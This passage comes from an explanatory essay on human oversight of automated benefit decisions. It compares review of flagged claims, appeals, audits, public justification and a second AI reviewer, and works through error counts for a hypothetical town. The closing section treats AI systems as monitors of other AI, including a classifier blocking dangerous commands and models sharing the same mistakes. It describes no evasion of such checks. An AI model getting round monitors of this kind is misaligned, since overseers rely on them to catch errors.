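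Claims that are hard for the program may also be hard for people. If the officials caught only 20% of the mistakes among the flagged claims, 207 would remain, more than with no review. But people are less likely to miss something that turns up often, and the town now has 900 hours to spare. If the town allowed 30 minutes for each flagged claim and the officials then caught 80% of the mistakes, 147 would remain. Even perfect officials would leave the 100 mistakes the program made with high confidence, because those claims aren't flagged.

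Sorting cases by difficulty can also help newcomers learn. In Gravity Spy, a project where volunteers classify noise in gravitational-wave data, software sends clear cases to beginners and ambiguous ones to experienced volunteers. According to *The future of hepatology*, volunteers with this support classified 95% of cases correctly, compared with 60% in a control group, and submitted nearly twice as many classifications. If a benefits office automated all its easy claims, new officials would lose the cases they learn from, and the office would face the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

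Reviewers may also find selective review more satisfying. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three computer scientists or psychologists checked an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer where they thought the AI was weak. The workshops explored how people experience the work, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

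Under selective review, no official looks at the other 9,000 claims, so only the people who chose the program and decided how many claims to flag can answer for them. A woman whose claim is refused in one of the 100 confident mistakes gets a letter, and her best chance of correcting the decision is to complain. In Europe, the stricter rules for solely automated decisions would apply to her case.

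### Reviewing only what people contest

Courts already work this way. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that people who lose a case have information about whether the decision was wrong. The woman, for example, knows that her pay in March covered three months, but the program may have no access to that information. If people with good grounds are more likely to appeal, a higher court can correct many mistakes while reviewing only some cases, which may be cheaper than making every first decision better. This also explains why the losing party, not the higher court, decides whether to appeal.

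Schwartz objects that Shavell's model lets people choose whether to appeal but treats the cases that reach the first court as fixed. A change in how the town decides claims, or in how easily people can appeal, might change who applies. Shavell (2010) points out that the person appealing may not gain what society would gain, for example when a reversal makes new law. A claimant who lost a few euros has little reason to appeal, even if the same fault affects thousands of others.

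Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, propose that people review AI decisions only on appeal. This saves time and lets the person affected raise facts that the system leaves out. Their example is a program that ranks patients waiting for a kidney partly by distance from the donor. Because Hawaii is so far from the mainland, a reviewer might justifiably depart from the ranking for a patient there. They also suggest that reviewers defer to the AI on some questions and decide others afresh. A reviewer might change the AI's reading of a spot on an X-ray only if it is clearly wrong, but decide without deferring to the AI whether a system is unfair. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence comparing such designs.

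Suppose 120 of the town's 200 mistakes are wrong refusals and 80 are wrong payments. People rarely appeal a payment in their favour, so the 80 wrong payments stay uncorrected. If half of the people wrongly refused appeal, and an official uses their evidence to correct 80% of their cases, 152 mistakes remain. If only one in ten appeals, about 190 remain. The true totals would be somewhat higher, because the official would also reverse some correct refusals.

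Few Americans appeal when health insurers refuse to cover treatment. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers running private plans for people on Medicare, the public scheme mainly for older Americans, fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that people insured through HealthCare.gov, which serves those who buy their own insurance, appealed fewer than 1% of about 85 million denied claims. Insurers upheld their decisions in 66% of these appeals. In a 2023 survey, only 40% of insured people believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

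These figures cover decisions by people as well as software, and they don't show how many uncontested refusals were wrong. About 3.6 million of the Medicare Advantage refusals were never appealed. If one in ten of those was wrong, there were about 363,000 mistakes, nearly as many as the 380,000 or so refusals reversed on appeal. A reversal also doesn't prove that the first decision was careless, because the original request may have lacked documents, as KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) points out.

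The same analysis found that in 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed, compared with 43% for large insurers on HealthCare.gov. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that this outside review may give insurers a reason to examine the first appeal more carefully.

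The official who hears an appeal usually knows that the program refused the claim, which may influence their decision. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments on legal judgments in which people who gave a verdict before seeing an incorrect AI assessment were closer to what the testimony supported than people who saw the assessment first. The heart-sound experiment had the opposite result, so the town would have to test this. But it could easily ask officials to work out the applicant's income from payslips before they open the program's calculation.

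### Who appeals, and who can make the organisation answer

UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials* describes Michal Horný's study of 51,299 denied claims from 2017 to 2019. Patients with household incomes below $50,000, or their doctors, were less likely than others to contest a denial, and less successful when they did. Horný's team found no link with education, though Huq expected both wealth and education to influence who appeals. Horný suspects the income gap arises because poorer people can't spend hours on the phone during working hours. The team could not tell whether the patient or the doctor had contested each denial, so part of the gap may come from clinics with too few staff.

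Horný recommends an online form that people can fill in at any time. Cohen and colleagues suggest free helpers, similar to public defenders, or a payment for people who win. They also mention fees and penalties to discourage weak appeals, but these would probably deter poor people most. KFF expects AI tools to help patients write appeals. If patients appealed half of the Medicare Advantage refusals, insurers would have to read about 2 million appeals a year instead of 470,000, and their reviewers could soon be as rushed as the officials who approve every claim.

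The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to involve people in deciding complaints, according to a question in the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026). In two years, users challenged 165 million decisions about posts and accounts through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

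Users can then go to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about Facebook, TikTok and other platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it made more than 10,200 decisions in a year, taking 65 days on average. It could review the disputed content in nearly 3,000 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. In more than 7,000 others, mostly about suspended accounts, the platform did not send the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. Most of its users therefore won without the platform having to justify its actions. The centre's decisions aren't binding, and it doesn't get consistent information on whether platforms carry them out. An appeal can hold an organisation to account only if the reviewer has access to the records and the power to change the result.

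### Auditing the whole system

Appeals alert the town only to problems that people notice and complain about. Cohen and colleagues describe a hospital algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to estimate how much care they needed. Black patients had cost less to treat, so the algorithm recommended fewer resources for them than for other patients with the same needs. No patient could see this from their own case, and a doctor reviewing one recommendation at a time would probably have missed it. Cohen and colleagues suggest considering similar appeals together, but people who don't know that they got less have no reason to appeal.

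An auditor can find a pattern like this by comparing groups, if she checks enough files from each. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 claimants are seasonal workers, and the program gets 60 of their claims wrong, or 12%, and 140 of the other 9,500, or about 1.5%. A random sample of 400 claims would include about 20 from seasonal workers, with two or three mistakes among them, too few to rule out chance. If the auditor picked 200 files from each group, she would expect about 24 mistakes among the seasonal workers and 3 among the others. At an hour a file, the audit would take 400 hours. Correcting the fault would leave 140 mistakes, fewer than when the officials spent six minutes on each flagged claim.

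The auditor has to think to compare seasonal workers with other claimants. Complaints can suggest which groups to compare, so the town has good reason to run appeals and audits together. The town can also test the program with invented families whose right answers it knows, and repeat the test after every update. In Allegheny County, where some database searches wrongly returned zeros, a test family with a known history might have revealed the fault much sooner.

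An audit of the program alone can miss errors that arise when people use it. Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, argues in ECGI's *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”* that many rules require a person to make the decision but test only the algorithm's predictions. She and two colleagues use a mathematical model to show that removing a characteristic such as race from an algorithm can increase disparities when the person making the decision is biased. For example, if an official assumes that single mothers hide income, a score that included family status could show that a particular mother is low-risk, while one that ignored it might leave the assumption in place. The town therefore has to sample its final decisions as well as the program's proposals.

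Software can do some of the checking. A program may become less accurate when the data changes, for example because more applicants have irregular work, even though it seems to be running normally. Monitoring tools check for such changes and can block an update that fails a test. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring and auditing tools. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic use or over long periods.

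Audits don't give applicants a hearing. They can make managers answer for the program, but only if someone outside the office sees the results. Robodebt went ahead despite internal legal advice against it, so another internal warning might not have stopped the scheme.

### Justifying the system in public

Of the 41 policies on human oversight that Green surveyed, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human input. None required agencies to test, before adopting an algorithm, whether people could oversee it.

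Green gives a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court as an example of where this leads. The court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing, provided the score did not determine the sentence, and it upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

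In the first of the two stages of Green's alternative, the agency writes a report that justifies using the algorithm. The agency must rule out uses that are unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is, which for Green include facial recognition by the police. For other uses, it must consider how much the decision needs individual judgment and how well the algorithm has performed in open tests. If the decision needs little judgment and the algorithm is reliable, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide unless experiments show that the algorithm helps them.

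If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency must also show that they can do it. Green suggests testing this quickly with members of the public, then with the officials who would do the job, and monitoring those officials afterwards.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the algorithm without approval. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For US state and federal agencies, he suggests the existing procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how its final version responds to them.

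The cost of testing is a serious objection for small agencies. The town could hardly show that reviewing flagged claims had cut its mistakes from 200 to 187, because chance alone would typically move the yearly total by about 14. Towns that use the same program could share one large trial, though their officials and claimants would differ. Delay is another problem, because officials who decide claims alone also make mistakes, and Green's plan doesn't require them to prove their accuracy first. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still make other changes.

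Public approval could also go wrong. Benefit claimants are usually a minority, and a council that wanted to look tough on fraud might approve a program that treats them badly. It might also reject an accurate program because of a scandal elsewhere. But the report would make it harder to hide a known fault. The officials behind Robodebt, for example, would have had to state its legal basis in public. Green's plan also identifies the leaders who chose the system before anything goes wrong, making it harder for them to blame an official afterwards.

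### A second AI as reviewer

A second AI system could check all 10,000 claims without getting tired. Software can be the better reviewer, as Anthropic's classifier was when it stopped far more dangerous commands than professional testers did. Suppose the second AI disputes 60% of the first one's mistakes and 1% of its right answers. If the town always followed the second AI, it would keep 80 of the first one's mistakes and add 98 new ones, for a total of 178.

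This gain could disappear if both AIs make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that different language models often choose the same wrong answer. If the second AI disputed only 25% of the first one's mistakes, the total would rise to 248, which is worse than having no reviewer.

The town could instead send its officials only the claims that a second AI disputes. If the second AI disputed 60% of the mistakes, the officials would get 218 claims, of which 120 are wrong. They would correct 48 and wrongly change about 3 right answers, leaving 155 mistakes in total. If it disputed only 25% of the mistakes, 183 would remain. The officials might trust the second AI too readily and wrongly change more right answers, but they would have so few claims that the town could give them an hour for each. The second AI would select claims for review, as the program's own confidence did in selective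 review, and it could select them better if it had different information. For example, the first system could work from tax records and the second from the applicant's payslips.

Adding a second AI doesn't make any additional person accountable for the decision. If both systems get an applicant's claim wrong, the second one doesn't help her unless she can appeal to a person.

The totals in the table all start from 200 mistakes in 10,000 claims, but they rest on different assumptions about reviewers, applicants and software. They therefore show what each arrangement depends on and aren't a ranking.

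| Arrangement | Fewer errors | Someone who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every case | No, with a program this accurate: 414 mistakes | The official, if they had the time, information and power to refuse |
| Reviewing flagged cases | Slightly, if the program knows when it is unsure: 187 | The official for flagged cases; for the rest, whoever decided what to flag |
| Appeals | Only where people complain: 152 if half of those wrongly refused appeal, about 190 if one in ten does | The appeal reviewer, if they can see the records and change the result |
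| Audits | Yes for repeated faults, once somebody fixes them: 140 | Managers, if outsiders see the results |
| Public justification before use | Yes, if it keeps out bad programs and untested forms of review | The agency's leaders |
| A second AI that sends disputed cases to an official | Yes, but less if the two systems share mistakes: 155 to 183 | The official for disputed cases; for the rest, whoever chose the two systems |
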